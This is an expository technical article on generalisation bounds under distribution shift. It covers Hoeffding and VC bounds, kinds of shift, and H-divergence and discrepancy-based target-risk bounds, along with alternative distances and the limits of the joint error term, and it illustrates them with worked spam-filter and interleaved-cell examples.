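# Generalisation bounds under distribution shift: what risk on training data guarantees about a new population

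## Risk, samples and shifted populations

A generalisation bound is an inequality that uses a predictor's error on a finite sample to give an upper limit on its error over a whole population, and it holds with a stated probability. The classical bounds assume that the sample comes from the same population on which the predictor will be used, but often it doesn't. In an example from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018), a hospital trains a program to mark tissue on images from its existing MRI scanners and then installs a new scanner. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts with a mail provider that trains a spam filter on current users' messages and wants to adapt it for a new user. The source is the population from which the labelled sample comes, the target is the population on which the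 predictor will be used, and distribution shift is the difference between them.

The spam filter will do for the vocabulary. An input x is a message, and its label y is "spam" or "not spam". A predictor h assigns a label to every possible input. A population is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels: some probability of meeting each message and, for each message, some probability that the recipient counts it as spam. (Two people can disagree about the same newsletter, so the label need not be a fixed function of the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises existing theory for assuming that it is, although Ben-David and colleagues already let their labelling function take fractional values.)

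A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical predictions, the squared difference is common. The risk of h is its expected loss over a population, written R_S(h) for the source and R_T(h) for the target. The empirical risk, R̂_S(h), is the average loss on the m_S labelled source examples. Under 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, and the empirical risk can be computed by counting mistakes in the sample. The risk itself can't be computed from the sample because it depends on the whole distribution, which is unknown.

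### A fixed predictor and a fresh sample

Suppose first that h was already fixed before anyone drew the sample, and that the examples are independent draws from the source. Then the m_S losses are independent random numbers with mean R_S(h), and the empirical risk is their average. The law of large numbers implies that the average approaches the mean eventually, but gives no margin for any particular sample size. Wassily Hoeffding supplied one in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper of 1963. For losses between 0 and 1 and any t > 0,

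P( R_S(h) − R̂_S(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2 · m_S · t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the form that people use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2 · m_S) ).

Suppose a filter mislabels 4% of 10,000 fresh source messages, and δ is 0.05. The square root is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so the source risk is at most about 5.2% with 95% confidence. The inequality uses nothing about the messages except that losses lie between 0 and 1.

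The confidence parameter δ refers to the draw of the sample. If the provider repeated the exercise many times with new samples, at most about one in twenty would produce a ceiling below the true risk. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin only from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points, because δ enters through a logarithm, but halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

### Choosing the predictor with the same data

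The bound can fail if h was not fixed beforehand. Suppose 1,024 predictors label messages by independent coin flips and are compared on ten labelled messages. Each has a true risk of 50% and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a predictor is chosen because it got all ten right, applying Hoeffding's inequality to its empirical risk of zero gives a ceiling of 39%, supposedly with 95% confidence, even though its true risk is 50%.

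In training, a learner starts with a hypothesis class H, such as all linear rules over word counts, and empirical risk minimisation returns the member of H with the lowest empirical risk. That member's empirical risk may be low partly by chance in this particular sample. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which requires the empirical risk to be close to the risk for every member of H at once. If this holds, the two are close for whichever member the learner picks, regardless of how it picks.

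For a finite class the proof takes one more step, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set out in full. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So it is enough to allow each member of H a failure probability of δ/|H|, where |H| is the number of members. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

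|R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2 · m_S) ).

The margin also depends on the size of the class only through a logarithm. With a million candidate predictors and the same 10,000 examples, the margin is about 3.0 points, so the upper bound for the filter with 4% measured error is 7.0%.

Most classes of interest are infinite, so counting their members is useless. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension. A class H shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, the rules "positive below a, negative otherwise" on a number line shatter any single point but no pair, because no such rule makes the left point negative and the right one positive, so d = 1. Intervals on the line have d = 2, since no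 interval can make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have d = 4, and linear rules on p features have d = p + 1. In these examples d equals the number of free parameters, but this is not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rounded sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

The standard VC bound then has this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

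R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / m_S ),

where C is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the population. Read the other way round, a margin of ε takes a number of examples of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show, no guarantee that is uniform over H and valid for every population can improve on that order. Infinite d is fatal. If H shatters a set of 2m points, then for any learning algorithm there is some population on which a member of H makes no errors at all, and yet the algorithm, given m examples, has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a predictor with risk of 1/8 or more.

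Constants matter in practice. Vapnik proved a version whose margin is √( (d · (ln(2m_S/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m_S ). For 10,000 examples and linear rules on ten features that is about 10 points. For linear rules on 5,000 word counts it is more than 100 points, and the bound is vacuous: the ceiling lies above the worst possible error rate. Zhao (2024), in *Robust Learning under Distribution Shifts*, gives the same warning about the VC bound in general. (Choosing how rich a class to use, given this cost, is the business of structural risk minimisation.)

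When labels are plentiful, a simpler approach is to keep some of them out of training and use them as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Because the test set played no part in training, the trained predictor is again a fixed predictor relative to it, and the margin of 1.2 points applies whatever H was. The figure of 5.2% is therefore about as good a guarantee for the source population as a practitioner could reasonably expect.

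### A different population

None of this carries over to the target population by itself. As Kouw and Loog point out, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between an empirical risk and the true risk on the population the sample came from, which is not the target risk.

Suppose that 10% of the new user's messages are in a language that no source user ever received, and that the other 90% follow the source distribution exactly, labels included. Then

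R_T(h) = 0.9 · R_S(h) + 0.1 · R_new(h),

where R_new(h) is the filter's error rate on the messages in the new language. No source example bears on R_new(h), so without further assumptions it could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in the source ceiling of 5.2% and the worst case for the new language gives 0.9 × 5.2% + 10%, or about 14.7%.

If the source sample grows without limit while the measured error stays at 4%, Hoeffding's margin shrinks to zero and the upper bound on the target risk falls from 14.7% to 13.6%. Even a filter with no source errors would have an upper bound of 10%. Neither more source data nor a sharper inequality can lower these bounds further, because the source data would look the same whether the filter got every message in the new language right or every one wrong. With a 4% source error, the target risk would be 3.6% in the first case and 13.6% in the second.

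About 1.1 points of the difference between the measured 4% and the guaranteed 14.7% are sampling error, which more source data would reduce. The other 9.6 points are the population gap, which information about the target can narrow but more source data cannot. If the provider had good reason to believe that the filter errs on at most 20% of messages in the new language, the ceiling would fall to 6.7%. This reduction would depend entirely on that belief, so the lower ceiling would be only as reliable as the reasons for it.

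Bounds for more realistic shifts have the same structure. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds how far the result of empirical risk minimisation on the source falls short of the best available choice on the target by a sum of three terms. The first is a distance between the two populations, scaled by the sensitivity of the loss. The second is the difference between the lowest expected losses attainable in the two populations. The third is the sampling term, which is the only one that contains the sample size n and shrinks as 1/√n.

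### Which part of the population changed

A joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given an input, or into the distribution of labels and the distribution of inputs given a label. Kinds of shift are usually named for which of these distributions changed. The everyday examples here come from Kouw and Loog.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. For example, someone who wants to know whether a city's residents find it overpopulated might ask people on the main square. Residents of the crowded centre are over-represented there, so the sample has the wrong mix of districts, but a person from a given district would give the same answer on the square as at home.

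In label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, a factory that adopts a better maintenance policy has fewer faults, but its faulty machines behave as they did before. The right prediction for a given input can still change. Suppose a certain vibration occurs in 80% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. The probability that a machine with this vibration is faulty is 89% if half of all machines are faulty, but 30% if one in twenty is.

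Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels for a given input. For example, a hospital that predicts whether flu patients will go into remission or develop complications might start counting more conditions as complications. A patient with the same age and symptoms could then have a different label.

The filter and the new language fit the definition of covariate shift only trivially. The source has no labels for inputs it doesn't contain, so assuming that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations puts no limit on R_new(h). Arguments that rely on covariate shift therefore usually also assume overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Real shifts can also mix the pure types, and Kouw and Loog write that in the general case learning "will often not be possible at all" unless something else relates the two populations.

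### What the data can show, and two kinds of guarantee

A practitioner may have up to three kinds of data. Labelled source examples are usually the most plentiful, and they are used to estimate R_S(h). Unlabelled target inputs are often easy to get, since the provider can look at the new user's inbox before the user has marked anything. They show how the inputs have shifted (the provider would get the 10% by counting messages in the new language), but without labels they cannot show concept shift. Labelled target examples, such as the few messages the new user has already marked as spam or not, are the scarcest.

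Those few examples are the only direct evidence about R_T(h). If they were drawn at random from the target and not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them with the target in place of the source. The difficulty is that their number, m_T, is small. A hundred examples give a margin of 12 points at 95% confidence, which is hardly useful. A thousand give 3.9 points, so if a filter errs on 8% of a thousand labelled target messages, the bound on its target risk is 11.9%. This is lower than the 13.6% that unlimited source data could give in the example, and it needs no assumption about how the populations differ.

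The literature also uses "generalisation bound" for two different promises. A risk bound puts a ceiling on R_T(h) for a given predictor, as in all the worked numbers so far. An excess-risk bound puts a ceiling on R_T(ĥ) − min R_T(h′), where ĥ is the predictor that the learner returned and the minimum runs over all h′ in H. Within a single population, uniform convergence delivers both. If every member's empirical risk is within ε of its risk, then for any competitor h′

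R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h′) + ε ≤ R(h′) + 2ε,

where the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε. This can be small for a filter that nobody should use: if the best linear rule is wrong on 30% of the target and the learner's rule on 31%, the excess is a single point.

Under shift, excess-risk bounds also include the gap between populations. Tian (2024), in lecture slides on learning with no target data, bounds the target risk of a source-trained predictor by the lowest target risk in H plus three terms. The first is a VC term of order √(d/m_S) that accounts for sampling error. The other two measure how much the labelling functions and the input distributions differ, and neither depends on m_S. Even if both were zero, the bound would still be relative to the lowest target risk in H, which is unknown.

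To decide whether to deploy a particular filter, we need an upper bound on its own target risk, which is harder to get. Ben-David and colleagues assume only that each sample consists of independent draws from its own population. They note that an absolute bound would need a stronger assumption, such as a specific relationship between source and target. Their bound on target risk is instead relative to the combined source and target risk of the best single predictor in H, which depends on target labels.

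## Bounding target error by source error and a divergence

A bound on target risk in terms of source risk needs some measure of how far apart the two populations are. The obvious choice is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs. Let P_S(B) be the probability that a source input falls in the set B, and P_T(B) the same for a target input. The L1 distance, or variation distance, is

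d₁(S, T) = 2 · sup_B |P_S(B) − P_T(B)|,

where the supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the limit of the largest values, over all measurable sets B. The distance is 0 if inputs have the same distribution in both populations, and 2 if the populations have no inputs in common.

The first theorem in the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues uses this distance. Let f_S(x) be the probability that input x has label 1 in the source, and f_T(x) the same in the target. For every predictor h,

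R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever is smaller. One can prove the theorem by changing one thing at a time. Keep the source inputs but label them with f_T, which changes the risk of h by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. Then swap the source inputs for target inputs. The expected loss at each input lies between 0 and 1, so its average moves by at most the largest gap |P_S(B) − P_T(B)|. (That is only half of d₁, so the theorem is looser here than it needs to be.)

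For the spam filter with a 4% source error and 10% of target messages in a new language, the largest gap is 0.10, so d₁ is 0.20. The labelling term is zero because we may average it over source messages, where the labelling has not changed. The theorem therefore bounds the target error by 24%, or by 14% with the halved distance, while the direct calculation gives 13.6%.

That calculation used a distance known by construction. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge two faults in using the L1 distance in practice. First, no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Two samples from the same continuous distribution share no points, so the set of points in the second sample contains all of that sample and none of the first. The distance computed from the samples is therefore 2, although the true distance is 0, and more data doesn't help. Second, the supremum is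 over every measurable set, but the only differences that matter are those that can affect the errors of members of H.

### Restricting the comparison to H

Both faults go away if the supremum runs over a smaller family of sets. In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, took over a distance that Kifer and colleagues had used to detect changes in data streams, and applied it to the sets that members of H label 1. This is the H-divergence:

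d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup over h in H of |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|.

The H-divergence is never larger than the L1 distance, and it can be estimated from samples if H has finite VC dimension. But it compares the probabilities that the source and target distributions assign to sets where a single hypothesis predicts 1, while bounding target error requires comparing their probabilities on sets where two hypotheses disagree.

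Suppose each message either has a link or doesn't, and comes from either a known or an unknown sender. In the source, half of the messages have both a link and an unknown sender, and half have neither. In the target, half have only a link and half have only an unknown sender. H contains two filters: one flags links and the other flags unknown senders. Each filter flags half of the messages in either population, so the H-divergence is 0. Now suppose that, in both populations, the messages that should be flagged are exactly those with a link. The link filter makes no errors, so the joint error λ is 0. The sender filter also makes no errors on the source, but it is wrong about every message in the target.

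A bound of the form "source risk plus H-divergence plus λ" would therefore equal 0 for a predictor whose target risk is 1. The 2006 theorem has this form. Its proof replaces the set on which two predictors disagree with the sets on which a single predictor outputs 1, and that step fails for some classes of predictors.

The 2010 paper measures disagreements instead. Write R_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and R_T(h, h′) for the same on a target input. The class HΔH contains, for each pair of members of H, the function that equals 1 exactly where the two disagree. The HΔH-divergence is

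d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|.

In the example it is 2, the maximum, because the two filters never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target.

### The proof

Let h* be the member of H with the lowest sum of source and target risk, so that λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*). For any h in H:

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*)
2. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h, h*) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T)
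3. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h) + R_S(h*) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T)
4. R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Line 1 is the triangle inequality for classification error. If h is wrong about an input, either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree. Line 2 replaces the disagreement rate on the target with the rate on the source. These rates differ by at most half the divergence, because the supremum includes the pair (h, h*). Line 3 applies the triangle inequality on the source, where at least one of h and h* is wrong whenever they disagree. Line 4 combines the two risks of h* into λ.

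The proof uses the comparison predictor h* because the divergence covers only disagreements between members of H, and the true labelling function may not be in H. Substituting h* for the true labelling function adds two error terms, R_T(h*) in line 1 and R_S(h*) in line 3. The proof does not assume covariate shift. If labels depend on inputs differently in the two populations, the difference appears in λ, which the next section discusses.

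The two uses of the triangle inequality can make the bound very loose, because they add up the errors of h* and its disagreements with h as if the worst case always held. Suppose the populations are identical and h is h*, with an error rate of 10%. The bound is then 10% + 0 + 20% = 30%, although the target error is 10%.

### From populations to samples

Line 4 still contains two population quantities, R_S(h) and the divergence. Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues replaces only the divergence with an estimate and keeps the true source risk. Suppose that u unlabelled inputs are available from each population, and let d̂ be the same formula as d with sample fractions in place of probabilities. Their first lemma, which they adapt from Kifer and colleagues, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

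d_H ≤ d̂_H + 4 · √( (d · ln(2u) + ln(2/δ)) / u ).

For HΔH they put the VC dimension at no more than 2d. The bound uses half of the divergence and so needs half of this margin, which turns the 4 into a 2. (Theorem 2 as printed has a 4. That is still valid, only looser, and later surveys repeat it.)

The VC bound from the previous section takes care of R_S(h). Allow each of the two statements a failure probability of δ/2, and by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, for every h in H,

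R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( (d · (ln(2m_S/d) + 1) + ln(8/δ)) / m_S ) + ½ · d̂_HΔH + 2 · √( (2d · ln(2u) + ln(4/δ)) / u ) + λ.

*Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a sum of the same five terms with larger constants.

Computing the first term requires only labelled source data. The second and fourth depend only on d, δ and the sample sizes. The third requires only unlabelled inputs from the two populations, though its exact value can be very hard to compute. Computing λ requires target labels.

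The sampling terms can be large. For linear rules on ten features (d = 11), with 10,000 labelled source messages, 10,000 unlabelled messages from each population and δ = 0.05, the source term is 9.9 points and the divergence term is 29.8 points. For a filter with a 4% measured source error, the bound on target error would be nearly 44% even if the measured divergence and λ were both zero. Using a fresh test set, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies, cuts the source term to 1.4 points. The divergence term stays the same because h* is unknown and the supremum has to cover every candidate.

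### A classifier that tells source from target

To compute the empirical divergence, one has to find the set with the largest difference between its share of the source sample and its share of the target sample. That is a classification problem. Label the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, pool them, and look for the rule that separates them best. If err is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class attains on the 2u pooled inputs, then

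d̂ = 2 · (1 − 2 · err).

The divergence ranges from 0, when the best rule does no better than guessing (err = ½), to 2, when it separates the samples perfectly (err = 0). The formula assumes that the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, so if one rule has 70% error, another has 30%. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) derives a version without this assumption.

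For the HΔH-divergence, the domain classifier has to come from HΔH. If H consists of linear rules, each classifier in HΔH combines two of them and outputs 1 where they disagree. In practice, people usually train a single linear classifier, which approximates the H-divergence instead.

The lowest classification error is hard to find. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that even approximating the error of the best linear separator is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, so they minimised a smooth substitute for the error count. Suppose the best rule in the class would confuse 10% of the pooled inputs, but training finds one that confuses 25%. Half of the true empirical divergence is 0.80 and half of the estimate is 0.50, so the supposed upper bound is 30 percentage points too low. The estimate is never too high, because any particular classifier identifies one set on which the samples differ,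 and there may be another on which they differ more.

The theorem needs an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, but Ben-David and colleagues (2010) describe their estimate as a lower bound on the empirical H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. They chose it because it requires only an algorithm for empirical risk minimisation. An exhaustive search would give the exact empirical divergence, but it would take too long for linear rules. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, give the time to list all the ways that linear rules can label n points in p dimensions as of order n to the power 2p, which is about 10⁸⁶ for 20,000 points and ten features.

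This estimate also inspired a family of training methods. A domain-adversarial network learns features that are useful for the task but do not let a domain classifier tell the populations apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still starts from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but warns that making the inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information. The 2006 theorem also assumes a fixed representation. If a network learns its features from the same samples, H has to include every predictor that the training could have produced. A domain classifier's failure on the final features is then weak evidence that the divergence of this much larger class is small.

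### Interleaved cells

An artificial example shows how much the restriction to H can matter. It is a variant of a construction with interleaved points described in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). The interval [0, 1] is divided into 100 cells of equal width, numbered from the left. Source inputs are uniform on the even cells and target inputs on the odd ones.

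The union of the even cells contains every source input and no target input, so the L1 distance is 2. The bound in the first theorem is therefore vacuous for every predictor.

Now let H be the threshold classifiers, which give one label below a cut and the other label above it. Two thresholds with the same orientation disagree on the interval between their cuts. If the interval covers exactly one even cell, it contains 2% of the source and none of the target, a gap of 0.02. A longer interval cannot have a larger gap, because each additional even cell comes with an odd cell that cancels it. Thresholds with opposite orientations disagree on the complement of such an interval, which has the same gap. So half of the HΔH-divergence is 0.02.

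Suppose that in both populations the label is positive below 0.37 and negative above. Then λ = 0, since the threshold at 0.37 makes no errors. A predictor with its threshold at 0.32 is wrong on cells 33 to 37. Two of these are even and three are odd, so its source risk is 4% and its target risk is 6%. The bound is 4% + 2% + 0 = 6%, which equals the target risk.

The divergence grows as the class becomes richer. If H contains all rules that switch label up to k times along the line, two members can disagree on k separate intervals, each covering a single even cell. Half of the divergence is then 0.02 · k, which is 20 points for ten switches and 100 points for fifty, where the bound becomes vacuous. Redko and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two samples that overlap in the plane. A nonlinear classifier separates them fairly well but a linear one can't, so their divergence is large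 for the nonlinear class and small for the linear class. A richer class may contain a better h*, which lowers λ, but it can also increase the divergence because its rules can detect more differences between the populations.

Even for thresholds, the 2 points are easier to derive than to estimate from samples. Thresholds of both orientations have d = 2, so with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each population, the sampling margin on half the divergence is about 13 points.

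### Other distances

The proof uses the divergence in only one step, to bound how much an average disagreement changes from one population to the other. Any distance that bounds this change can replace it. *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) attributes the variety of distances in later algorithms to the difficulty of estimating the H-divergence, and proposes the Stein discrepancy as another. The main alternatives differ in which functions they use to compare the populations and in what they require of the loss or the predictors.

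| Distance | Largest source–target gap over | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | all measurable sets of inputs | a loss between 0 and 1; no reliable estimate from samples |
| HΔH-divergence | sets on which two members of H disagree | 0-1 loss, finite VC dimension |
| Discrepancy distance | losses between two members of H | a loss that obeys the triangle inequality |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel's function space | disagreement functions that belong to this space |
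| Wasserstein distance | functions with slope at most 1 | disagreement that changes gradually with the input |
| KL divergence | all functions, on a logarithmic scale | overlap, and a bounded or light-tailed loss |
| f-domain discrepancy | scaled losses between the given predictor and members of H | the triangle inequality; overlap for the KL version |

The discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues is the measure most closely related to the HΔH-divergence. It is the most that the expected loss of one hypothesis in H, measured against another, can differ between source and target. For 0-1 loss it equals half the HΔH-divergence, and it also covers regression losses. Mansour and colleagues estimate it using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs on the actual sample, so the margin of error can be smaller than one based on the VC dimension when the data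 are benign.

They also rearranged the bound. Let h_S be the member of H with the lowest source risk and h_T the one with the lowest target risk. For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality,

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + R_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + R_S(h_S, h_T).

The proof uses the triangle inequality to split the target error of h at h_T, replaces the target disagreement between h and h_T with their source disagreement plus the divergence, and then splits the source disagreement at h_S. For the predictor with a 10% error rate, where line 4 gave 30%, this bound gives 10%. Neither bound is always lower, and this one doesn't need fewer target labels, since h_T and its risk both depend on them.

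For squared loss, the discrepancy is easy to compute. If H consists of linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, it equals four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two second-moment matrices. Squared loss violates the triangle inequality, so the rearranged bound doesn't apply, but Mansour and colleagues give another guarantee for kernel methods that penalise large weights. It compares the predictor trained on the source sample with the one the same algorithm would produce from a labelled target sample. At every input, their losses differ by at most κσ · √(disc/ρ), where κ bounds the size of the kernel, σ is the steepness of the loss and ρ is the strength of the penalty. In place of a λ term, this result assumes that the target labelling function belongs to H and that both labelling functions agree on the source sample.

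This suggests reweighting the source examples to reduce the discrepancy, which Mansour and colleagues do with a linear program for 0-1 loss and a semidefinite program for squared loss. However, if two members of H disagree exactly on a region without source examples, no weighting brings the discrepancy below the fraction of the target distribution in that region. For the messages in the new language, this lower bound is 10 points.

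Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not require a search for a classifier. A kernel is a similarity score for pairs of inputs, and it defines a space of functions, each with a norm that measures how rough it is. The MMD is the largest difference between the source and target means of any function in this space with norm at most 1. Its square equals the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two. We can estimate this from pairs of sample points, and for a bounded kernel the estimation error shrinks as 1/√u whatever the number of features. If every disagreement function x ↦ ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) lies in the space and has norm at most B, the same proof gives a bound with B times the MMD in place of half the divergence. This condition is restrictive because, under 0-1 loss, a disagreement function jumps between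 0 and 1, and the function space of a common smooth kernel contains no such jumps.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one population into the other. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the two populations' means of any function with slope at most 1. Wang and Mao (2022) prove in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + β · W(S, T) + λ if the loss between any two predictors obeys the triangle inequality and changes by at most β per unit of input distance. This extends a result for binary classification by Shen and colleagues (2018).

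In the interleaved cells, all the source mass has to move by one cell, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. For soft classifiers whose disagreement has slope at most 2, the gap is therefore at most 2 points, but allowing a slope of 100 raises the bound to 100 points, which makes it vacuous. The slope has the same role here as the number of label switches had before. The distance also depends on the units of the inputs, and its estimate converges very slowly when there are many features.

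The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the source is the average of the log density ratio over the target. For losses between 0 and 1, Wang and Mao show that source and target risk differ by at most √(KL/2), using the smaller of the divergences in the two directions. This bound has no λ because the divergence is between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. The divergence splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the labels given the inputs, and the second part again requires target labels. For a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, they also give a bound that uses only the input part but includes λ.

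The new language makes the KL divergence of the target from the source infinite, because the source gives those messages zero probability. In the other direction the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, which gives a margin of 23 points, compared with 10 from the halved L1 distance. For a bounded loss, the L1 margin is never larger than the KL margin. According to Wang and Mao, however, the KL divergence is usually easier and more stable to minimise in training. For the interleaved cells, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, which bounds the average gap over random training samples, and avoided it by deriving versions of their bounds with other divergences and with the Wasserstein distance.

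### Fixing the predictor, and a faster rate

The proof uses only the pair h and h*. After training, h is known, so the supremum needs to run only over the other predictor. Several later distances use this idea. One, by Kuroki and colleagues (2019), holds one predictor fixed as the best source predictor. According to Redko and colleagues, it is much easier to estimate for 0-1 loss than the discrepancy distance and never gives a looser bound.

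In 2024 Wang and Mao, in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, combined a fixed h with the f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. Their f-domain discrepancy has a simple form in the KL case with 0-1 loss. For each competitor h′ in H, let p be the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree, and q the share of target inputs. The discrepancy D is the largest value, over all h′, of

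kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is never larger than the full KL divergence between the input distributions, and it gives the bound R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2D) + λ. D can still be infinite when the source and target don't overlap. In the interleaved example, for instance, moving a threshold from one edge of an odd cell to the other changes predictions only on the target, so p is 0 while q isn't.

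The square root is costly when D is small. If D shrinks as 1/n with the sample size n, the square root shrinks only as 1/√n. Wang and Mao remove it by localisation, which means that they admit only competitors with source risk at most r. For such competitors,

q ≤ D/C₁ + (1 + C₂) · p,

where the constants have to satisfy a condition that C₁ = 1.25 and C₂ close to 1 meet. Suppose that the competitor that determines D disagrees with h on 1% of the source and 3% of the target. Then D is 0.013. The square-root version only guarantees that q is at most 17%, and the localised version guarantees just over 3%.

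The sampling terms can then also shrink as 1/n, the fast rate, but only if the source risks of h and of the admitted competitors are close to zero. A small r may exclude h*, and the best remaining competitor can have a joint error larger than λ. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) criticises earlier work for restricting the divergence to predictors that fit the source without examining how this affects the rest of the bound. Wang and Mao do account for this effect, and recommend setting r above λ. The fast rate is therefore useful when a single predictor is nearly perfect on the source and also good on the target.

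Wang and Mao also trained networks to minimise source error plus their discrepancy. On Office-Home, a benchmark of 15,500 images in four styles, the best version averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 68.5% for the earlier f-divergence method they set out to repair. These figures are evidence for the training objective but don't measure how tight the bound is.

With h fixed, algorithms must still maximise over h′, and they again replace the count of disagreements with a smooth surrogate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports that such surrogates are Bayes inconsistent, meaning that optimising the surrogate need not optimise the disagreement itself, even with unlimited data. The estimate can then be too low however large the sample is.

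*Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) lists among current results the discrepancy bounds of Awasthi and colleagues (2024), which hold for all weightings of labelled source and target data at once. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) considers existing theory insufficient for analysing the error of pre-trained models and calls for new tools. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) argues that a model can fail on the target even when the HΔH-divergence is small, because that divergence compares only inputs. It replaces the HΔH-divergence with a divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This can detect concept shift, but estimating it from samples requires labelled examples from both populations.

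## The joint error term and what unlabelled data cannot show

The joint error λ, the lowest sum of source and target risk in H, can be large for two reasons. H may have no good predictor for one of the populations, for example because no linear rule separates spam from other mail. Or H may have a good predictor for each population, but the two contradict each other, for example because one user wants the newsletters that another reports as spam. If every member of H mislabels at least 15% of source messages, then λ is at least 15%. Labelled source data can therefore show that λ is large but not that it is small, because λ also includes a target risk.

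### Two targets that produce the same data

For any source and any target A, there is a possible target B with the same distribution of inputs but every label reversed. A learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs receives data with the same distribution in both cases, whatever the sample sizes.

Let h_A and h_B be the members of H that attain the joint errors λ_A and λ_B. Reversing the labels turns every correct prediction into an error, so R_B(h) = 1 − R_A(h) for every h. Then

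λ_A + λ_B = R_S(h_A) + R_S(h_B) + 1 + R_A(h_A) − R_A(h_B)

≥ 1 + R_S(h_A, h_B) − R_T(h_A, h_B)

≥ 1 − ½ · d_HΔH(S, T).

The middle line applies the triangle inequality once in each population, and the last line uses the definition of the divergence. If the divergence is small, which is when the rest of the bound is useful, at least one of the two joint errors must be large.

In the interleaved cells, where half of the divergence for thresholds is 0.02, λ is 0 if labels are positive below 0.37 in both populations, and 0.98 if the target's labels are reversed. The threshold at 0.37 has no source errors in either case, but its target risk is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The bound is valid in both cases, at 0.02 and 1, and the two values differ only because of λ. A procedure that computed an upper limit on λ from these data, and was right 95% of the time for either target, would have to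 return at least 0.98 in 95% of samples, even when λ is 0.

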